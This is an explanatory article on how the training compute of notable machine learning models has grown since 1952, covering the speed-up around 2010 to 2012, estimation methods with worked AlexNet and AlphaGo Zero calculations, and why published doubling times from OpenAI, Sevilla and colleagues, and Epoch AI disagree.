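# The change in the growth rate of AI training compute around 2010 to 2012

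## What training compute is and how its growth is measured

Until about 2010, the computation used to train notable machine learning models doubled roughly every 20 months, in step with the long-run improvement of computer hardware. Since then it has doubled roughly every six months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports both rates, based on 123 models published between 1952 and 2022. The later rate has held up as the data have grown. *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, which is also a doubling roughly every six months.

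### Deep learning and the year 2012

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the function, measuring the error in the output and changing the parameters slightly to reduce it. In deep learning, the function is a neural network with many layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own parameters, adds up the products and passes the results on. The trained parameters determine which features of an image or a sentence the network responds to, whereas older methods often depended on features that people designed by hand.

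Most accounts date the start of deep learning to September 2012, when AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet competition. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet was a large network, it did far better than traditional techniques, and its developers trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, designed for drawing computer graphics, do many simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists almost entirely of such calculations. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as a starting date because earlier networks shared some or all of AlexNet's features.

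### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Some authors prefer a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

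Developers often train a system several times to compare settings before choosing a final version. The definition of training compute excludes these trial runs, mainly because papers seldom report them, so the figure understates the compute used by the whole project. It includes pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model's total also includes the compute of any pretrained model it builds on, even one from another developer, while later fine-tuning on a narrower task goes in a separate column. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

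Training compute is sometimes confused with chip speed or data-centre capacity. The compute of a training run depends on how fast the chips are, how many the developers use, for how long, and how busy they keep them, so it can grow much faster than chip speed. A data centre's capacity covers many jobs at once, including running finished models. In an influential 2018 analysis of compute trends, OpenAI measured the compute of single training runs because limits on parallel processing had kept developers from applying all their hardware to one model, and because the compute of one model seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

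Training compute measures an input, not a model's importance. Epoch AI lists the 2017 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than it lists for VGG16, an image classifier from 2014.

### Two ways to estimate it

Many papers do not state the training compute of their models, so researchers have to reconstruct it. OpenAI used two methods to do this, and AlexNet's developers published enough detail for both.

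One method is to count the operations:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The training set held 1.2 million images, and AlexNet made 90 complete passes through it, called epochs. Classifying one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Each multiply-add multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the product to a running total. These are two operations, which is why the calculation includes a factor of 2. Some software counts a multiply-add as one operation, so its figures can be half as large.

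The factor of 3 accounts for the extra computation that training requires. Classifying an image takes only a forward pass through the network's layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes two calculations per layer, each about as large as the forward one. One determines how the layer's own parameters should change, and the other determines how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. The forward and backward passes together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. This is a rule of thumb, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at between one and three times the computation of the forward pass, depending on the layer and on how many examples the network processes between updates.

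(The rounded factors above multiply to 4.86 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably from less rounded inputs, and Epoch AI lists the same number.)

The other method starts from the hardware:

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

AlexNet's developers reported training it for between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. No chip sustains its peak speed in practice, because data takes time to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some workloads do not divide evenly among the chip's processing cores. The last factor, utilisation, is the share of peak speed that the chip delivers. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs, based on its own experience.

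The two results differ by only about 6%, which makes the hardware method look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% on single GPUs running image networks, and that range alone would put the estimate for AlexNet anywhere between 4.5 × 10¹⁷ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations whenever a paper gives enough detail.

OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three for models since 2012. That looks realistic, because OpenAI confirmed most of its figures with the people who had built the models, and when Epoch AI applied both methods to the same model, the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Compute is harder to estimate for older models because computers varied more and papers often omitted details of the set-up. For those models, OpenAI claimed only the right order of magnitude (power of ten).

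Secrecy also makes the training compute of recent models hard to estimate. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label that corresponds to an error of up to a factor of 3, 10 or 31. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4 in the least certain category because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For some models whose compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI bases its estimate on test scores and how much compute other models needed to score as well. It advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute affects performance, because the reasoning would be circular.

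A threefold error in an estimate is small compared with the range of training compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 660,000 times as much as AlexNet. At the pace of growth since 2010, a threefold error in one model's compute is equivalent to misdating the model by about nine months. Before 2010, growth was slower and estimates were rougher, so a tenfold error is equivalent to misdating a model by about six years, in a series that runs for more than five decades. A bias distorts the measured growth rate only if it grows or shrinks over the years, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor leaves the rate unchanged. To allow for random error, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two, then fitted their trends to 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

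### Which models count

No complete record of trained models exists, so each published growth rate describes a selection. The datasets cover notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, historically important, widely used or a major advance on earlier results. Sevilla and colleagues, who call them "milestone" models, set the citation threshold at 1,000 but used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect many citations.

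Epoch AI's current criteria are stricter on citations and add a cost test. According to *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised task, or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than a million dollars and at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. The cost test can therefore admit a model because it used a lot of training compute, which is the quantity whose growth is being measured.

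Coverage is also uneven over time. In June 2026 the full database, which includes both notable models and others, held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward. Epoch AI's staff took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically for others, so the early trend depends largely on which models later writers mentioned.

Frontier models are a narrower group, the models with the most training compute at the time of their release. Epoch AI's *Overview* limits the group to the top ten.

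### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart a metre high, with GPT-3 at the top, AlexNet would sit less than two thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom edge. Researchers therefore plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis stands for multiplication by ten. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears on such a chart as a straight line:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (year)

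The line's slope, b, is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year. A lasting change in the growth rate, such as the one around 2010 to 2012, bends the line, while a one-time jump in compute shifts it upward without changing its slope.

Researchers report the growth rate either as a doubling time or as an annual growth factor. If compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. For a doubling time of 5.6 months, that factor is 2^(12/5.6), or about 4.4. Doubling exactly every six months would give a factor of 4, but Epoch AI uses "doubling every six months" as a rounded description of 4.4.

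| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth per year | Growth if sustained for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Moore's law, in its usual form | 1.4× | 32× |
| 21.3 months | Sevilla and colleagues, models before 2010 | 1.5× | 50× |
| 5.6 months | Sevilla and colleagues, models since 2010 | 4.4× | 2.8 million× |
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, models from 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 42 billion× |

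Doubling times make fast rates look closer together than they are. The doubling times in the last two rows differ by little more than two months, but after ten years, training compute growing at the faster rate would be about 15,000 times what it would be at the slower rate.

### Moore's law

Growth before 2010 is usually compared with Moore's law, which began as an observation about the cost of making chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until manufacturing defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer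 History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised the rate. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices. Designers were running out of wasted space to eliminate, so he expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling about every two years, the rate people now cite.

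Moore's law in this strict sense covers only how many components fit on a chip, not how fast computers run, how much anyone spends on them or how many chips work on one problem. It is a projection that the semiconductor industry adopted as a target and organised its work to meet, not a law of nature. In everyday use, Moore's law means that computing performance doubles every two years, and writers on AI usually mean this looser version when they compare training compute with it.

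The looser version is a useful baseline because it shows how fast training compute can grow on a constant budget. If performance per dollar doubles about every two years, a laboratory that spends the same amount on each new project, and trains for the same length of time, will also double its training compute about every two years. Doubling every six months requires something more, such as larger budgets, longer training runs or chips better suited to the task.

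## Measured growth before and after the break

### The first estimates

Later measurements build on a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who looked for well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the sample. Training compute across these systems doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute in 2017 as AlexNet did in 2012.

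Those two systems alone imply nearly the same rate. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.3 months over five years. The calculated rate therefore depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is far from settled. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists the program at 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than a two-hundredth as much. The lower figure may leave out the games the program played against itself to generate its training data.

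OpenAI also designed the 2018 sample to represent research that used large amounts of compute. It listed several important results that needed little compute, but left them out of the trend. One was the variational autoencoder, a method for generating images, which appeared more than a year after AlexNet and used at most about a thousandth as much compute.

In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added ten older papers to the company's earlier data, starting with one from 1959 on the perceptron, an early neural network. The training compute in these results doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. On a logarithmic chart, the combined results formed two periods, with the slope changing around 2012.

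Histories of AI usually describe a series of booms separated by "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. The OpenAI team concluded that these swings had only a small effect on training compute, but the evidence is thin. The ten papers span 53 years, with an average gap of about five years, and each estimate is meant to be right only to the order of magnitude. At a doubling time of two years, compute takes six to seven years to grow tenfold, so growth could have stalled for several years without being visible in the data.

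### A larger dataset

Sevilla and colleagues wanted to see whether these results would hold in a larger sample, so they compiled a dataset of 123 models, three times the size of any earlier one. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system that learns, report experiments, advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of notability. When several papers described the same system, the researchers kept the most influential one. They found candidates in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals.

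They then removed models that had used unusually little compute for their time, defined as those whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within a year and a half of them. This removed five models, many of them from relatively new areas of research such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They kept models that had used unusually large amounts of compute because they wanted to study the most advanced systems.

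With the remaining models, they split the data at 2010 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each part. They then resampled the data 1,000 times, a method called the bootstrap, and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on individual models in the dataset, but it can't account for models missing from it.

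### Growth before 2010

For the 19 models from 1952 to 2009, compute doubled every 21.3 months, with an interval of 17 to 29 months. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, almost ten orders of magnitude. OpenAI's estimate of two years and the usual version of Moore's law both fall within the interval, so the data cannot show whether early training compute grew in step with Moore's law or slightly faster.

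Sevilla and colleagues give the doubling time before 2010 as 21.3 months in their tables, roughly 20 in their abstract, and 18 in their conclusion. The 21.3 months from the regression is the best supported, and the 18 matches none of their fits. The choice has little effect on the size of the break, because even 18 months is more than three times the later doubling time. It has a larger effect on total growth in the early period, since compute that doubled every 18 months would have grown about 60 times as much between 1952 and 2010 as compute that doubled every 21.3 months.

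### Growth since 2010

For all 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, compute doubled every 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. On the logarithmic chart, this line is almost four times as steep as the one before 2010. At the earlier pace, compute would have grown about a hundredfold in those 12 years. The fitted line rises about 60-million-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP. (An online summary by Sevilla and colleagues mentions growth of 10 billion times since 2010, which presumably compares a small early model with one of the largest in the dataset.)

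The paper's headline figure for this period, a doubling time of 5.7 months, excludes the models trained with the most compute. From late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, some companies trained models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute expected from the main trend. Sevilla and colleagues analyzed these "large-scale" models separately from the rest, which they called "regular-scale". Training compute doubled every 5.7 months (interval 4.3 to 9.0) for the 72 regular-scale models and every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1) for the 16 large-scale models.

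The dates given for the 5.7-month figure are probably wrong. The summary table labels it 2010 to 2022, but the number of models and the doubling time match the 2012 to 2022 fit in a more detailed table in the paper. For regular-scale models from 2010 onwards, the detailed table lists 77 models and a doubling time of 5.6 months, the same doubling time as for all models from that date. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

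The case for a separate large-scale group is much weaker than the case for a change around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to reproduce their selection, 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of the same period. When they lowered the threshold to 0.54, the doubling time of the large-scale group rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold. This does not show that two separate groups exist, because a threshold would also produce an upper group if the models formed a single widely scattered trend. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise.

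The change in slope is not subject to the same doubt, because the doubling-time intervals for the two periods do not overlap. The interval for the earlier period begins at 17 months, and the widest interval for the later period ends at nine. The regular-scale trend was also steady within the later period. The doubling time was 5.3 months for models from 2010 to 2016 and 5.9 months for regular-scale models from 2016 to 2022.

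Individual models nevertheless lie far from the line. In the fit for all 98 models, publication date accounts for 70% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's list, two notable models appeared within 15 days of each other in December 2013, and TransE, which represents facts as relationships between entities, used about 2,700 times as much compute as the variational autoencoder. The doubling time describes how the average changed, so it is a poor guide to the compute of any particular model.

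### Record-setting models and separate fields

The average could also move because the mix of models changed. Sevilla and colleagues made two checks relevant to this. In one, they used only record-setting models, those trained with more compute than every earlier model in the dataset. In the other, they fitted separate trends for computer vision, language, games and all remaining fields.

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
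|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting | 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4 to 30.4 |
| Record-setting | 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.1 to 11.9 |
| Record-setting | 2016–2022 | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.3 to 19.3 |
| Vision | 2009–2022 | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 2009–2022 | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 2009–2022 | 13 | 4.5 months | no clear trend |
| Other fields | 2009–2022 | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

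Record-setting models are useful because adding more low-compute models to the dataset cannot change which models hold the records. The change of slope also appears among the record-setters, and the intervals for the periods before and after 2009 do not overlap. But the samples are tiny, and a single project that used a very large amount of compute can dominate them, so the paper advises against relying on these fits.

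AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, show how much one or two models matter. Their estimated compute was so high that several later models fell short of the record. Without those two programs, the last period has nine record-setting models instead of seven, and their doubling time falls from 8.5 to 7.5 months. (With both programs included, the text of the paper gives a doubling time of one year, which does not match the 8.5 months in its table.)

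Training compute for vision and for language has each grown at close to the overall rate since 2009. A shift of researchers from fields that use little compute to fields that use more therefore cannot be the main reason the total has grown over that period. Because the separate trends all start in 2009, they do not show whether each field had its own break.

For games, the interval runs from a negative doubling time, which would mean compute was shrinking, to one of 35.5 months. The authors suggest that they had too few models, that different games may behave like different fields, or that researchers had not pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere. The game models also come from a mix of huge corporate projects and much more modest ones.

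### What newer data changed

Epoch AI has continued to expand the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues created. By May 2024 it contained 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Using the larger dataset, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year, close to the paper's 4.4. For models released after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4 times a year, but the interval was 1.5 to 11.8, so those two years alone are weak evidence of whether the trend continued.

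The 2024 results varied more between groups of models. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
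| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models at each date | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI also tested whether a single straight line was the right description of growth since 2010 by comparing it with three alternatives: a line that bends once, a line that breaks and may jump to a new level, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. It scored each one on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, because a more flexible curve almost always fits past data better. For notable models, none of the alternatives was reliably better than the straight line, although Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

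For frontier models, a bent line fit better than a straight one in every resampled version of the data. It implies that growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. This fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3 times a year. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers before 2018 ran experiments that were small relative to the computing power available to them. They could scale up quickly until their training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, after which further growth required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Even after growth slowed, frontier compute grew much faster than training compute had before 2010.

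Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, the highest rate in the table. Epoch AI attributes this to language models using little compute at first, then catching up around the time of GPT-3 in 2020 with the models that used the most compute in other fields. Since then, compute for the largest language models has grown at about the same rate as for the frontier as a whole. The rates for individual companies are broadly similar, at 5.3 times a year for OpenAI, 4.9 for Google DeepMind and 7.1 for Meta, but all three estimates are imprecise.

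As a further check, Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest models of 2023 from GPT-3, assuming fourfold or fivefold annual growth. The projection was between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fall within these ranges.

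This test is easier than a real forecast because the growth rates come from data that include both models. With data only up to mid-2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. At those rates, the predictions for GPT-4 range from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate falls within that range, but the upper end is almost nine times the lower end.

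### The current figures

Epoch AI's current page on growth since 2010 gives a rate of 4.4 times a year in the text but 4.7 in the regression table (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2, based on 428 models). The page does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the text and the table come from different versions of the data. The list of models runs to September 2025, when the database held more than 3,000 models, but the description of the method refers to a database of just over 2,700. At least part of the page is therefore out of date, though it is not clear which growth rate is newer.

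The discrepancy has little practical effect. The lower rate lies inside the interval for the higher one, and the doubling times are 5.6 and 5.4 months. Over 15 years, the two rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of about 2.7, less than the error Epoch AI allows for even its most reliable compute estimates.

Training compute has grown slightly faster for the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports growth of five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The dashboard's figure covers the top five models at each date, whereas the 2024 report used the top ten. This difference should matter little, because Epoch AI found in 2024 that any cut-off between five and twenty models gave frontier growth of 5.2 to 5.4 times a year since 2010.

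The dashboard reports a total increase of about 10,000 times since 2020. Growth of five times a year would produce that increase in less than six years, so the trend probably includes little or no data from 2026.

### Closed models and GPT-5

Very little is known about the training compute of models released in 2026 whose developers keep the details private. The list on Epoch AI's page about growth since 2010 has no models from that year. In its 2026 summary of findings, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other developers may well have trained larger models since then without disclosing enough for an estimate. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 did 28 months earlier, so the record grew just under fourfold a year.

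GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is also missing from the list. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much compute for each new numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably broke that pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This is an inference because OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model.

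Post-training is the phase after pretraining in which developers improve a model's behaviour and its performance on particular tasks. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make much better use of post-training in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. Epoch AI calls the size of the reduction a rough estimate based on limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

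OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time than the company had, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead of it in coding. So OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the whole project, including experiments, probably used more compute. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Training compute leaves out those experiments, so it can fall while a developer's total compute use rises.

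Because of the same shift, the models trained with the most compute were no longer always the best. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Growth of five times a year would have increased compute more than 50 times. The largest training runs still grew at the faster rate, but Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute, did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories.

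It is also becoming less clear what a model's compute total should include. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI notes that it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. Including it could give a model that seems to have used little compute one of the highest totals of its time.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon account for a large part of the total, after which developers could expand it only by increasing their whole training budget. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of high-quality data or suitable post-training tasks prevented this. Epoch AI's later pages contain no compute estimate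 that could test the prediction.

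## Why estimates of growth after 2012 disagree

OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. A third analysis implies a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. All three used similar methods to estimate the compute of individual models, but they differ mainly in the years they cover and in how they treat a few exceptionally large systems, above all AlphaGo Zero. Estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of more than 200, depending on whether they include the compute used for the games it played against itself.

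### The choice of years

To compare their result with OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to their own data for the same years, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017. They then fitted trends to the later years and to the whole period, with and without the large-scale models that lie far above the main trend.

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
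|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 months | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 months | 5.4 to 14.6 |
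| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

For the period OpenAI studied, the dataset behind the 5.7-month estimate gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, from about twice as many models as OpenAI used. The gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months appears only when later models are added.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute doubled every 3.7 months before AlphaZero and every 4.5 months after it, but only every 5.7 months overall. This is possible because they fitted each line separately, so the lines do not have to meet. The earlier line reaches 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, while the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. DeepMind's Go programs raise the end of the earlier line, and the many 2018 models trained with modest compute lower the start of the later one. A single line through all 93 models spans this drop, so it is flatter than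 either of the shorter lines. Without the large-scale models, the drop shrinks to a factor of five.

Estimates from short periods also have a wide margin of error. The interval for 2012 to 2017 includes doubling times of both 3.4 and 5.7 months, so these data cannot show whether compute grew faster in those years than over the whole decade.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. Compute may have followed a single trend that slowed, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or large-scale models may have split off from the main trend in late 2015, while the remaining models grew at much the same rate before and after 2017. In that case, OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time mixes steady growth with a one-time jump, because its sample starts with AlexNet on the main trend and ends with AlphaGo Zero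 far above it.

A jump of the size they describe, about a hundredfold, would be enough to explain the difference. Compute that doubles every 5.7 months would double between ten and eleven times in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and a hundredfold jump adds almost seven more doublings. A single line drawn between the two programs would then show compute doubling every 3.5 months.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favors the two-trend interpretation, partly because OpenAI's trend did not continue after 2017 and partly because the largest projects seemed to have a different kind of budget. It cites rough outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II), and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

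Neither argument is strong. The end of OpenAI's trend rules out a single trend that kept its pace, but not one that slowed. The budgets are hard to interpret, and Sevilla and colleagues say they cannot tell without inside knowledge whether these projects were a new category or a continuation of existing growth. They name 13 models, including DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably be placed inside or outside the large-scale group, which has only about 20 members.

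The large-scale group did not follow a steady trend of its own either. Its doubling time rose from 3.0 months before AlphaZero to 8.7 months afterwards, and the two intervals do not overlap. The paper suggests several causes for slow growth at the top:

- The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 made hardware scarce. In 2021, graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price.
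- Developers had to learn how to divide very large models among many chips.
- Training costs were approaching the limits of some budgets.
- Companies may have kept their largest models secret.

These may all have contributed, but a few extremely high estimates in 2017 would flatten the later trend even if none of them did.

### The apparent stall after 2017

Alex Lyzhov's LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021) added his own estimates for newer systems to OpenAI's chart. By his count, the compute of the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and he expected such a run to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

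Some of the new estimates were rough. Lyzhov put AlphaStar at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but a reader later pointed out that he had confused Google's TPU chips with the boards that hold several of them, and corrected the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP. The correction does not affect his conclusion, because GPT-3 was still the largest system of the period.

The conclusion depends much more on AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues report that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The estimate implied by OpenAI's analysis gives a ratio of about 2.2. Both ratios imply a doubling time of more than two years, but they measure growth from one extraordinary program. Larger models soon followed. Epoch AI lists PaLM, a Google language model released a year after Lyzhov's post, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3.

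### What AlphaGo Zero's total includes

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute up to AlphaGo Zero, where a two-year doubling time would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰. An earlier Epoch AI review had named AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models to exceed 10²³ FLOP.

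The program's design explains how the totals can differ so much. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two processes that ran at the same time. In one, called self-play, the program played against itself to produce training data. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which followed a promising line of play to a new position and then used the neural network to judge it. The other process drew positions from recent games and adjusted the network's parameters (weights) so that it would better predict the moves the simulations favored and the eventual winner.

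The cost of both processes depends on the cost of one forward pass through the network. Almost all of that computation takes place in 39 blocks, each containing two convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every point on the board. Each layer has 256 filters, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 area in 256 input channels. With 361 points on the board, and two operations per multiply-add, one forward pass takes:

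39 × 2 × 256 × 256 × 9 × 361 × 2 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Its weight updates used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and training on a position takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 3 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Over the same 40 days, the program played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues do not report the average length of a game, but at 200 moves each, self-play took:

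29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

On these assumptions, self-play took about 490 times as much compute as the weight updates. The total for the updates is within about 3% of Epoch AI's figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the difference disappears if the network has 40 blocks, the rounded number in the paper's main text. Epoch AI's list does not show how the figure was calculated, but the figure cannot include self-play, because a single move in each of the 29 million games would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than twice as much.

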